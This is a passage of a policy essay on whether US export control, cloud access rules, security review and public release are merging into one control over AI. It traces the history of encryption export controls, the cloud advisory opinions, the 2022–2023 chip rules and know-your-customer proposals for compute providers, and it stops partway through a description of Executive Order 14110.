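# Export Control, Cloud Access Rules, Security Review and Public Release: Are They Merging into One Control over AI?

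## Four controls and who held them

Export control, cloud access rules, security review and public release are four ways of deciding who may use an advanced technology. In the United States, different institutions held these controls. Licensing officers in the Commerce Department ran most export control, while for most software the company that wrote it decided whether to release it to the public. In 2026 American officials began to apply several of the four controls to the same artificial intelligence (AI) models, which raises the question of whether they are merging into one.

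When a company in California finishes training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, someone must decide whether customers in Frankfurt or Shanghai may use it, and whether a Chinese engineer on the company's own staff may work on it. The model runs on scarce, expensive chips that most users rent, so someone must also decide who may rent them. Someone must judge how dangerous the model is, since it may, for instance, find flaws in software faster than defenders can fix them. Finally, someone must decide whether and when to release it to the public. Before 2025, different parties made these decisions.

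| Function | Purpose | Usual US decision-maker before 2025 | Legal basis | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Keep sensitive goods, software and know-how from certain countries, persons and uses | The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, with Defense, Energy and State | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Makes the transaction unlawful |
| Cloud access rules | Keep people from renting what they may not buy | The cloud company | Contract and sanctions law; Commerce had only proposed a duty to identify customers | Cuts the customer off from the rented machines |
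| Security review | Judge whether a technology threatens national security | For AI models, government testers working by agreement with companies | No law made a release wait for the result | Warns the company but does not stop it |
| Public release | Choose when, and how widely, to offer a model | The company | No special permission needed | Keeps the model in-house or among chosen partners |

Export control is the only one of the four with a full licensing apparatus. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Washington think-tank CSIS, William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, says officials have little room between controlling too little and controlling too much. If they control too little, adversaries obtain military capabilities. If they control too much, American firms lose the revenue that pays for their next products, and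 foreign buyers turn to other suppliers or build their own. Even here, authority is divided among agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, while the State Department licenses munitions and the Treasury administers sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which has no expiry date, and through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In 2021 a criminal violation carried up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

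The government hardly controlled cloud access. A Chinese firm that could not lawfully buy an advanced American chip could often rent time on one, and CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), from another Washington think-tank, pointed out that export controls did nothing to prevent it. This was because BIS held that its powers did not cover cloud services, a position that IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* traces through advisory opinions going back to 2009. The government's main move in the other direction was BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule that would have made providers of rented computing verify who their foreign customers were. BIS explained that the rule rested on an executive order about malicious cyber activity, not on the export statute. Unlike a licence, an identity check does not determine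 whether the customer may rent. A bill to bring remote access under ECRA passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Security review means an examination, by or for a government, of whether a technology threatens national security. In some fields, the outcome can be binding. When a foreign buyer wants to acquire an American company, an interagency committee reviews the deal and the president can block it. Newly trained AI models faced no binding review before 2025. The AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, tested models that companies agreed to hand over, but its results were not binding. The government has since reconstituted it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a mandate more focused on national security. RUSI's *Gatekeeping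 the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence institute, describes that change as one of several signs that access to frontier models is becoming a security matter.

That left public release to the companies, which have long withheld models or released them in stages. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019 to give people time to assess the model between stages, and laboratories now often give "trusted partners" a model before, or instead of, everyone else. RUSI finds the terms of this access fragmented and ad hoc, with each laboratory setting its own for each kind of user. Even so, a company's decision to withhold a model is the broadest restriction of the four, because it shuts out Americans and foreigners alike.

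### Weights and access

A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which need software to run. If a company publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, the model is open-weight, and the company cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. If the company keeps the weights on servers it controls, the model is closed, and customers use it through a website or an API, an interface for sending requests to the model and receiving its answers. The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, limit what an account may do, and cut off a customer or a whole country within hours.

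Export law treats sending weights abroad differently from offering access through an API. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an export includes any "transmission out of the United States", so a company that sends a copy of its weights to a buyer abroad is exporting them. Storing unclassified software on a foreign server does not count as an export if the software has strong end-to-end encryption, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and the company does not deliberately store it in certain listed countries. With an API, only questions and answers cross the border, not the weights, and lawyers dispute whether that is an export.

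Existing law already links two of the four functions, because a company's decision to publish its model weights can remove them from export control. Unclassified software or technology falls outside the EAR once it is "published", which BIS defines as available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting a file on a public website is enough, but giving it only to customers who promise not to share it is not. A company might therefore need a licence to send its weights to a single laboratory in Shanghai but not to post them for the whole world. The exemption is a policy choice, and the government has narrowed it before. Some published encryption software remains under the EAR, as do ready-to-use computer files for making firearms.

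### How an export licence works

Nearly everything of American origin is "subject to the EAR", but that alone does not mean an exporter needs a licence. The requirement depends on whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it. An unlisted item can still require a licence if, for example, it is bound for a weapons programme.

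BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets a timetable for handling a company's application. BIS has nine days to approve the application, signal a refusal, return it or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have thirty days to make a recommendation. A department that wants a refusal must cite the statute and the regulation it relies on, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within fourteen days. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of more senior officials, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, both of which decide by majority vote, and finally to the president. The stages, including five days to appeal after each decision, add up to ninety days, the limit for resolving an application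 or sending it to the president. In practice it can take longer. Time spent on checks of a foreign recipient doesn't count toward the limit, for example, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the president has no deadline.

Before refusing a licence, BIS sends the applicant a written notice with the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the reasons and any changes that might lead to approval. The applicant has twenty days to respond. Unless BIS changes its decision, the refusal becomes final on the forty-fifth day after the notice, and the applicant then has another forty-five days to appeal. A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. BIS can attach conditions to it and can revoke it without notice.

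### Exports that never leave the country, and rules that nobody publishes

Two features of this system matter for AI because they let officials reach people and companies that an ordinary border control would miss.

The first control is the deemed export. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country. Under the guidance in BIS's *Deemed exports*, that country is generally the one where the engineer most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen is normally treated as Canadian. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or, according to BIS's licensing guidelines, to "protected individuals" under immigration law, a group that includes refugees. It covers source code, which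 people can read, but not object code, the compiled form that machines run. Deemed exports have been a small part of BIS's work. The Congressional Research Service counted 1,320 deemed export applications in 2019, about 4 per cent of the total, and some 44 per cent of the 1,320 concerned Chinese nationals. At an AI laboratory with an international staff, however, a new control on its technology could affect a fair share of the people who build the product.

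The other is the is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction or activity. Export rules, by contrast, are normally public and bind everybody. Each letter specifies the items or activities it covers, the policy officials will use to judge applications, and how to apply (BIS, 2024). A company that goes ahead without a licence faces the same penalties as for breaking any other licence requirement. The letter requires the company to seek permission and is not formally a ban, but in practice the difference can be small. Under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, for instance, officials may notify a company individually that it needs a licence, and they then review its application with a presumption of denial.

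Sources differ on when BIS may send is-informed letters. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published in the law and security journal Just Security, ties the power to activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. BIS's own guidance gives broader grounds, including military uses and other activities contrary to national security or foreign policy interests. The regulations are closer to BIS's account, since BIS lists at least eight separate clauses that allow it to send such letters. The letters can also cover items that no rule controlled before. According to Export Compliance Daily's trade-press report *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), chip companies received them in 2022, before the public rule on exports to China. Just Security points out that the government does not publish the letters, so a competitor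 or a member of the public may not know that the requirement exists.

### What would count as merging

Agencies that consult, share files or even vote together are coordinating, which is not enough to show that their controls are merging. Four departments already take part in the licensing procedure and can outvote one another, but their decision covers only one function. BIS states that its finding on whether the EAR covers an item "does not affect the applicability of any other regulatory programs", and it warns exporters that they may have to satisfy more than one programme for the same item.

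Functions merge, in the sense used here, only when one authority makes a decision that settles the matter for two or more of them. In a full merger, a single official finding that a model is dangerous might by itself bar its export, close rented computing to certain customers and delay its public release. A partial merger could join two functions and leave the other two separate.

The case is less clear when the law keeps the functions separate but a company cannot. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers after an export order that covered only foreign nationals. Similarly, under de facto licensing, companies need the government's consent in practice though no law requires it. Both situations can have the effect of a merger without its legal form, so the evidence for them has to come from what companies and officials did rather than from the wording of statutes.

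Five questions help to tell these cases apart:

1. Who decides? An agency that gives advice differs from one whose answer is final, and both differ from a company that may ignore the advice.
2. Under what law? Two controls may share an office and still rest on separate statutes, with different limits and different rights of appeal.
3. What triggers the decision? It might be a border crossing, a foreign customer, a test score or a launch date. If the same trigger starts several controls, they are closer together than their names suggest.
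4. Who sees the information? Test results that stay with the testers cannot drive a licensing decision, whereas results that reach the licensing office can.
5. Does a refusal in one function block the others, whether by law or because the company has no workable way round it?

This list of questions was written for this comparison, and no statute or agency uses it. The first and last questions matter most here. RUSI asks similar questions about the laboratories' own access tiers: who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse those left out have.

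Before 2025, BIS decided ordinary export licence applications under ECRA. The process applied if an item was listed or if its destination, use or recipient raised concern. Other departments reviewed the application and could appeal BIS's decision as far as the president. A refusal stopped only the proposed export. The company could still sell the same product to Americans, rent chips to run it and announce it publicly.

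## 1946 to 2000: separate regimes, and the case of encryption

Export control has been divided among departments since the early Cold War. Congress dealt with one kind of technology at a time and usually assigned each to a department that already understood the problem.

Nuclear technology was the exception, because Congress put almost all of it under one new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, nearly all information about making atomic weapons or fissionable material became "restricted data" as soon as somebody produced it, without an official having to classify it, and it stayed secret until an official released it. The Act also gave the Commission ownership of the country's fissionable material and of almost all the plants that made it. The Commission therefore controlled what companies built, what scientists published and what left the country. Congress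 accepted such broad control because the government had paid for most of the knowledge, and a leak might help another country build a bomb. In 1954 Congress let private companies build civilian reactors, but new restricted data still became secret automatically.

The State Department had licensed arms exports since 1935. Supplying weapons to a foreign government comes close to taking its side, so Congress treated arms sales as foreign policy, and continued to do so in the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Most other sensitive goods, such as machine tools and computers, went to the Commerce Department under the Export Control Act of 1949. These goods had far more civilian buyers than military ones, and a refusal lost an American company a sale. The Export Administration Act of 1979 therefore required officials to consider "foreign availability", meaning whether a buyer could get a comparable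 product elsewhere. The Arms Export Control Act had no such requirement, which later mattered for encryption.

The United States achieved little by refusing an export if a French or Japanese firm would make the same sale. From 1949 it and its allies therefore agreed on common lists of controlled goods through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government issued its own licences, but any member could block another's proposed sale of an embargoed item to the Soviet bloc. CoCom closed in 1994, when its old adversaries were becoming trading partners. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, included Russia and gave no member a veto over another's exports.

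By the 1980s, many officials had a part in controlling technology transfer. In 1983 President Reagan ordered a study for one comprehensive policy, and the White House's *National Security Study Directive on US Technology Transfer Policy* (1983) went to thirteen of them, including the secretary of state and the director of the FBI.

University research was especially hard to control because Soviet-bloc intelligence services collected it but American science depended on open exchange. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson concluded that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. The Reagan White House responded with the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, issued on 21 September 1985 as National Security Decision Directive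 189 (NSDD-189). It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the funding agency had to classify the work, and it had to consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. The directive thus left the government little room to require official permission for unclassified research.

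However, NSDD-189 covered only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it did not apply to a company's own unpublished work. It also made an exception for restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which left the export laws in force. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, soon criticized a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum.

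### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the most advanced methods were classified until the 1970s, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, largely handled policy on them. The government put most encryption on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of arms and military equipment, so a software company needed State's permission to sell it abroad. State relied on the NSA to assess the products, which made security review part of the export decision.

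American companies could still sell encryption of any strength at home, but this became less satisfactory as ordinary businesses began to need secure communications across borders. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) described a conflict between the government's need for signals intelligence and both the security needs of legitimate businesses and the markets of their suppliers.

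The internet then made it hard to tell a domestic release from an export. In June 1991 somebody posted Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program by Philip Zimmermann, to Usenet, a system of discussion groups that people abroad could also read. Zimmermann maintained that he had not posted it, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), and The Independent reported that a friend had. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case on 11 January 1996 without charging anyone and declined to explain why.

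Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), suggested in *News Release* why prosecutors might have dropped the case. His client might not have broken the law, or they might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. He was guessing, and he warned in the same message that exporting encryption software remained illegal. The prosecutor gave the Wall Street Journal a similar warning, relayed by McCullagh (1996) in *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*, cautioning people "against concluding the Internet is now free for export". The case settled no point of law, but it showed that releasing software free within the United States could lead to years of criminal investigation.

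### The move to Commerce

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, except for products designed or adapted for military use. In his memorandum, *Encryption Export Policy* (White House, 1996), he cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the market's value to American companies, and said that Commerce could now run the controls without compromising security.

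Clinton did not, however, treat encryption as an ordinary civilian product. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), the accompanying Executive Order 13026, exempted encryption from the foreign-availability rules. He had determined that exports could do harm even if foreign firms sold comparable products, and that arguing the facts in public or in court would expose classified information. The order gave the Justice Department a vote on the interagency committees that settle licensing disputes. It also required officials to control encryption software for what it could do, regardless of any information it might convey. Under the memorandum, an application had to pass both the national security and the foreign policy tests in the export statute, and encryption might return to the Munitions List if a later statute proved too weak to control it.

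That statute had lapsed in 1994. Clinton was keeping the export rules in force under emergency economic powers, as he acknowledged in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls* (1996).

The Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002) issued the detailed regulation, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), which took effect on 30 December. It treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export unless the site kept foreigners out. A site could do this, for example, by checking that each computer requesting the file was in the United States, warning its user about export law and obtaining an acknowledgement. The usual exemptions for published software, research and teaching no longer applied to this code. A printed book of the same code remained uncontrolled, though the bureau reserved the right to restrict pages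 that a machine could scan.

Export control, security review and control over public release had come together for encryption. One licensing decision determined whether a programmer could send code abroad and whether he could publish it online, and the departments responsible for security and law enforcement examined the product as part of that decision. The merger was still partial, because a refusal did not stop a company from selling the product to Americans or an author from printing the code. The fourth function, cloud access rules, hardly arose because few people yet rented computing power over the internet.

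### Source code as speech

Two professors, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, challenged the licensing rules under the First Amendment. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein had noticed that the government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which condense data into a short string from which nobody can recover the original. He wrote a program, Snuffle, that turned such a function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, officials told him he needed a licence for the source code, a set of instructions in English and even his academic paper. They dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, after he had sued.

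Judge Marilyn Hall Patel's *Memorandum and Order* of December 1996 held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. By then Clinton had ordered the licensing moved to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules too, and Patel ruled for him again in August 1997. The new rules stayed in force while the government appealed.

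On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. A government that licenses such speech must therefore decide within a short, fixed time, allow prompt review by a court, and go to court itself to justify the restraint. Commerce's rules set no deadline once an application reached the president and barred judicial review of a final refusal. Fletcher called her holding narrow and said that much software surely expresses nothing. In dissent, Judge T. G. Nelson argued that most people want encryption code in order to run it, and that the exemption for printed code showed the rules were aimed at what the code does.

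The panel's opinion stood for less than five months. The court's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger bench, and on 30 September 1999 Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew the opinion, so it binds no court. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the case went back to Patel. Accounts differ on how the case ended. Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, dates the final ruling to 8 July 2003 and says it rested on Bernstein's lack of standing. McCullagh (2003), writing for CNET, reported that the case was dismissed on 15 October, after the government promised not to enforce parts of the rules. In both accounts, the case ended without a court deciding whether the loosened rules were constitutional.

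The holding in Junger's case survived. He taught law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that its controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. On 4 April 2000 Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, held for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code. He added that national security interests can outweigh that protection, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new rules. The decision protected source code as speech, at least in that circuit, but did not rule out requiring a licence for it.

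### One product in 1995, 1997 and 2000

Suppose a company in Boston wants to sell an email program with 128-bit keys to a maker of car parts in Munich. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An eavesdropper who tries them one by one has about a trillion to test if the key is 40 bits long. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities, and a 128-bit key has far too many to search.

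In 1995 the program was legally a munition. The company had to register with the State Department as an arms exporter and apply for a licence, and the NSA would examine the product. The company could also ask State to transfer the product to Commerce's jurisdiction, but this was realistic mainly for mass-market programs with keys of about 40 bits. A 128-bit program for an ordinary foreign business was unlikely to be approved. Some companies therefore kept two editions of the same product. Netscape's web browser, for example, had 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for most other people.

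In 1997 the company dealt with the Commerce Department, which treated it according to how far it would change the program. Officials wanted the industry to adopt "key recovery", in which an approved agent typically keeps the means to unlock a user's messages. Officials with legal authority could then read the messages without the user's knowledge. Companies that helped to build such a system got easier terms.

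| Version of the program | What the company filed in 1997 | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| 40-bit, mass-market | A request for a single review, which could take as little as 7 days | If approved, the same treatment as other mass-market software |
| 56-bit, no key recovery | A request for review and a plan to develop or sell recoverable products | Permission renewable every six months, until the end of 1998 |
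| 128-bit, with key recovery | A request for review, normally naming an acceptable agent to hold the keys | Export to all but seven countries |
| 128-bit, no key recovery | A licence application, with about 40 days for processing | A case-by-case decision |

The company still needed a licence for the program it wanted to sell, and State, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could all review the application. It could export the 56-bit version without a licence, but under continuing supervision. The bureau estimated that a marketing plan would take forty hours to prepare and each half-yearly progress report eight. Renewal depended on meeting the milestones in the plan. Commerce was using export permission to influence how companies designed their products, not only where they could send them.

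From 14 January 2000 the company could export the 128-bit program without key recovery or a licence. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), it submitted a technical description of the algorithms, the key lengths and how the program used them. It sent a copy to an "Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland. The rule does not name the coordinator's agency, but the address is the NSA's. Thirty days after the bureau received a complete request, the company could ship to Munich unless officials had told it otherwise.

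Selling to the German government was harder, because the company needed a licence unless the bureau classed the program as a retail product. A retail product had to be generally available to the public and need little support from the seller, among other things. The bureau required no review of freely available source code. The author only had to send officials the code or its internet address by the time of posting.

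### Did free copying end the controls?

The usual lesson drawn from this episode, that the controls failed because software can be copied freely, has some truth. Nobody could have recalled PGP after June 1991, and when the bureau exempted public source code from review in 2000, it said this was partly to take account of the open-source approach to software development.

But free copying does not explain why the controls ended when they did. The main controls lasted more than eight years after PGP appeared on Usenet, and Clinton renewed them in 1996 knowing that comparable products might exist abroad. The controls also gave regulators leverage over companies, which had other products waiting for approval. Fletcher quoted a National Research Council finding that software vendors felt "at the mercy" of the regulators and so had reason to keep their complaints quiet. A free program on Usenet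 did not put strong encryption into the products that most people bought. For several years foreign customers of mainstream American software often got weaker keys than Americans did, and to that extent the controls worked, although how much intelligence they preserved is not public.

Lost sales explain more than copying does. Reinsch, who was in office during these changes, writes in the CSIS column that encryption was one of the technologies buyers sought elsewhere because American controls were too strict. This argument depends on foreign rivals offering a good enough substitute, whereas a freely copied program escapes control even if no other country can make one. The official documents support Reinsch's account. Clinton's memorandum cited the economic importance of the market, and in the 2000 rule the government promised to act if the European Union let its own companies export more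 freely. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, IBM, Microsoft, Sun and Hewlett-Packard were among those who commented on that rule, but they did so after it was published, so their comments show the industry's interest rather than its influence.

The lawsuits probably mattered too, at least for source code. The administration announced its new policy on 16 September 1999, four months after losing before the Bernstein panel, and the January 2000 rule gave people who publish code for free much of what Bernstein and Junger had sought. But the rule's stated reasons are security, law enforcement, privacy and electronic commerce, and its text does not mention the litigation, so the evidence for legal pressure is the timing. The attempt to trade export permission for key recovery had meanwhile failed. The two-year transition ended in 1998, and the 2000 rule let companies export strong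 encryption without key recovery.

Among today's AI models, open-weight models are the closest parallel to PGP. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) discusses one of them, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. But Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, whereas a frontier model needs large amounts of costly computing power to serve its users. A closed model can also stay on its owner's servers, so a government that can order the owner to cut off a customer has a power it never had over PGP. Reinsch's problem of substitution still applies to closed models, because a customer who loses access can look for another supplier.

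### The review that survived

In 2000, officials gave up most of their power to refuse encryption exports, but they kept the right to examine many products before export. The bureau wrote that the review was meant to classify a product and "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction", though it could suspend a company's exports while a review was pending. Exporters still had to report many sales twice a year, naming distributors and, in some cases, customers. The seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism remained off limits.

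Part of the rule applied to services. A foreign internet provider could use any American encryption product to serve the general public, but it needed a licence to use a non-retail product for a service specific to a government, such as running a private network for an agency. Permission therefore depended on whom the provider served as well as on who had bought the product.

Later in 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration issued another rule, also called *Revisions to Encryption Items*. It removed the thirty-day wait for the European Union and eight other countries, which also ended the distinction between government and private customers there. The filing duties were still in place in June 2010, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* revised the procedures for submitting encryption products and reporting their export.

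## 2009 to 2024: cloud computing, chips and voluntary testing

Export law covers transfers, such as shipping a machine, sending a file over a network or passing know-how to a foreign engineer. Cloud computing lets a customer in one country use a machine that stays in another. In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether its rules applied to cloud computing, and BIS's answer kept rented computing power largely outside export control for more than fifteen years.

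### Computing power as a service

In its reply of 13 January 2009, BIS treated providing computing capacity as a service. The provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology, so the EAR did not apply and the provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. The results of the customer's calculations might themselves be sensitive, but BIS did not consider the provider the exporter of those results, because the customer got the main benefit of taking them abroad. A customer outside the United States could not be the exporter either, because the rules used that term only for a person inside the country.

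A provider could still be exporting if it sent customers software or manuals to help them use the service, unless the material was publicly available. An American provider also needed a licence for any service it knew would directly help a missile programme in certain countries, or a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere. Treasury sanctions could require a separate licence to serve some customers.

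BIS already had one rule about remote use. Exporters could ship some high-performance computers without a licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS decided that the condition did not apply to a cloud in which work moved among many machines and nobody could tell which machine each customer was using. Officials could restrict remote use by attaching a condition to a particular exported machine, but they had little control over the cloud service itself.

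In the letter, BIS answered one company based on the facts the company had described, and warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. One of the facts described was that the provider could not see which application its customer was running. This mattered later, when people began to ask how much a cloud company knows about a customer who is training an AI model.

Two more opinions extended the reasoning. Under the second, dated 11 January 2011 in BIS's *Advisory Opinions*, a cloud provider needed no deemed export licence for the foreign administrators who ran its systems, according to *Cloud Computing* (2013), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In May 2011 a BIS official told Politico that the agency saw no need to amend its regulations for cloud services, according to another law firm's note, *Politico Quotes Partner Eric McClafferty on Export Control Challenges*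 (2011).

The third opinion concerned software that customers use on a remote server, sending it data and receiving the results without downloading the software itself. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that this involved "no export of software", though it might involve an export of technology. The company had asked about encryption products that some foreign governments could not obtain without a licence. BIS said that those governments could use the products on an American server without one. A private company in any foreign country except five under sanctions could also receive such software under a licence exception and let government customers run it. In 2000, by contrast, a foreign internet provider had needed a licence to use some encryption products for services specific to a government.

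DeButts (2014), on a technology law blog, thought the third opinion completed the guidance for companies that sell software as a service. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* had more reservations about it. BIS had considered whether a copy of the software moved, not what the foreign customer could do with it, yet a person abroad who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it just as if it were on their own computer. The Treasury might still treat the arrangement as a service to a sanctioned country.

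### What the chip rules left open

This distinction mattered little to the government while foreign customers could buy most of the hardware they might otherwise rent. On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added two categories to the Commerce Control List, 3A090 for the chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Officials would presume that most licence applications should be denied. BIS did not apply the new chip licence requirement to deemed exports, so American companies could keep sharing the related technology with Chinese engineers on their own staff.

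BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its population. All of these uses depend on calculations that a rented chip can perform as well as one the user owns. BIS also observed that China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military industry made it harder to tell which products were meant for weapons. This weakened any control that applied only when an American company knew what its customer was doing, including the main restriction that the 2009 opinion had left on cloud providers.

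A commenter on the rule pointed out that Chinese users could send their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States, and asked BIS to clarify its intentions in light of the 2009 and 2011 opinions. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the revised rule of that October, that it was "also concerned" about this and was still considering how to respond. It asked the public what further rules might be needed, and how a cloud company could tell that a customer was developing a large AI model. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) noted that the new rule put no restrictions on cloud providers.

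BIS closed one route to rented chips when its revised rule extended the controls to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo, even when those companies operated elsewhere. At the end of 2023, an American manufacturer needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a laboratory in Shanghai or to the laboratory's subsidiary abroad, and would probably not get one. The laboratory could not easily rent the chips from a Chinese cloud company with a data centre in a third country, because that company could no longer buy them either. But an American cloud company could rent the laboratory time on the same chips without a licence, unless sanctions applied or the company knew of a forbidden weapons use.

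Researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, told BIS that the October rule had dealt with the most worrying route, Chinese-owned data centres abroad. It had found little public evidence that users in China were training frontier models on other foreign clouds. Chinese law restricted the export of important data, and military users would not want to put their work on American machines. CSET expected the problem to grow as the chips available outside China improved, so its assessment applied only to early 2024.

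Closing the gap under the existing rules was also legally awkward. CSET explained that BIS would have to use its controls on the activities of "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. These controls can reach services, but a foreign cloud company could lawfully avoid them by removing US persons from its China sales team. CSET noted that Yotta, an Indian firm, had ordered 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips and needed no licence to import them. It advised against the restriction, arguing that it would take business from American firms, enlarge the market for Chinese chips and deprive Washington of information about Chinese AI.

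Others wanted BIS to act, but narrowly. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024) reported that one institute proposed beginning with military and intelligence users in China and with "extremely large frontier AI training runs". It wanted reporting rules first, so that officials could learn which Chinese companies were using cloud services.

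### Identity checks and the 10^26 threshold

The government already had a plan to identify foreign cloud customers, but it had made the plan to deal with hackers, who could rent American servers, attack from them and disappear. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. According to BIS, the department asked for comments that September. It did not publish a proposed rule until January 2024.

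Banks have long had to "know their customers", which means verifying who they are and watching for suspicious activity. American cloud companies had no such duty when they rented out advanced computing power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) adapted the idea to AI. They proposed that providers verify customers whose use passed a high threshold, keep records and report those who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Their proposal would also let BIS forbid providers to supply that much computing power to companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements.

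Providers could measure use from their billing records without inspecting a customer's data or code. They need only the number of chips, their speed and the hours of use. If a customer rents 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the chips together perform 4 × 10^18 a second and reach 10^26 operations after 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

A bill introduced in the House in July 2023 would have gone further and banned support for remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Congress did not pass it. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, mainly because Chinese customers would turn to their own industry or to other countries' clouds. They also thought the cloud offered better control than the chip trade. A cloud company can see how much computing power a customer is using and cut off access at any time, whereas an exporter cannot recall a chip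 or control its use after delivery.

A customer can weaken that advantage by dividing the work among providers. If the customer in the example spreads its 10,000 chips equally among three providers, none of them sees more than about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS, Heim and Egan (2023) suggested that providers also report customers approaching the threshold and use cryptographic methods to find shared customers without revealing the rest. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews research in which software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody had systematically tested that software against customers trying to hide what they were doing.

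### One order, two statutes

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It brought AI models and rented computing power into the same set of instructions, with several reporting duties:

- Developers of the largest models were to tell the government about their training and share the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.
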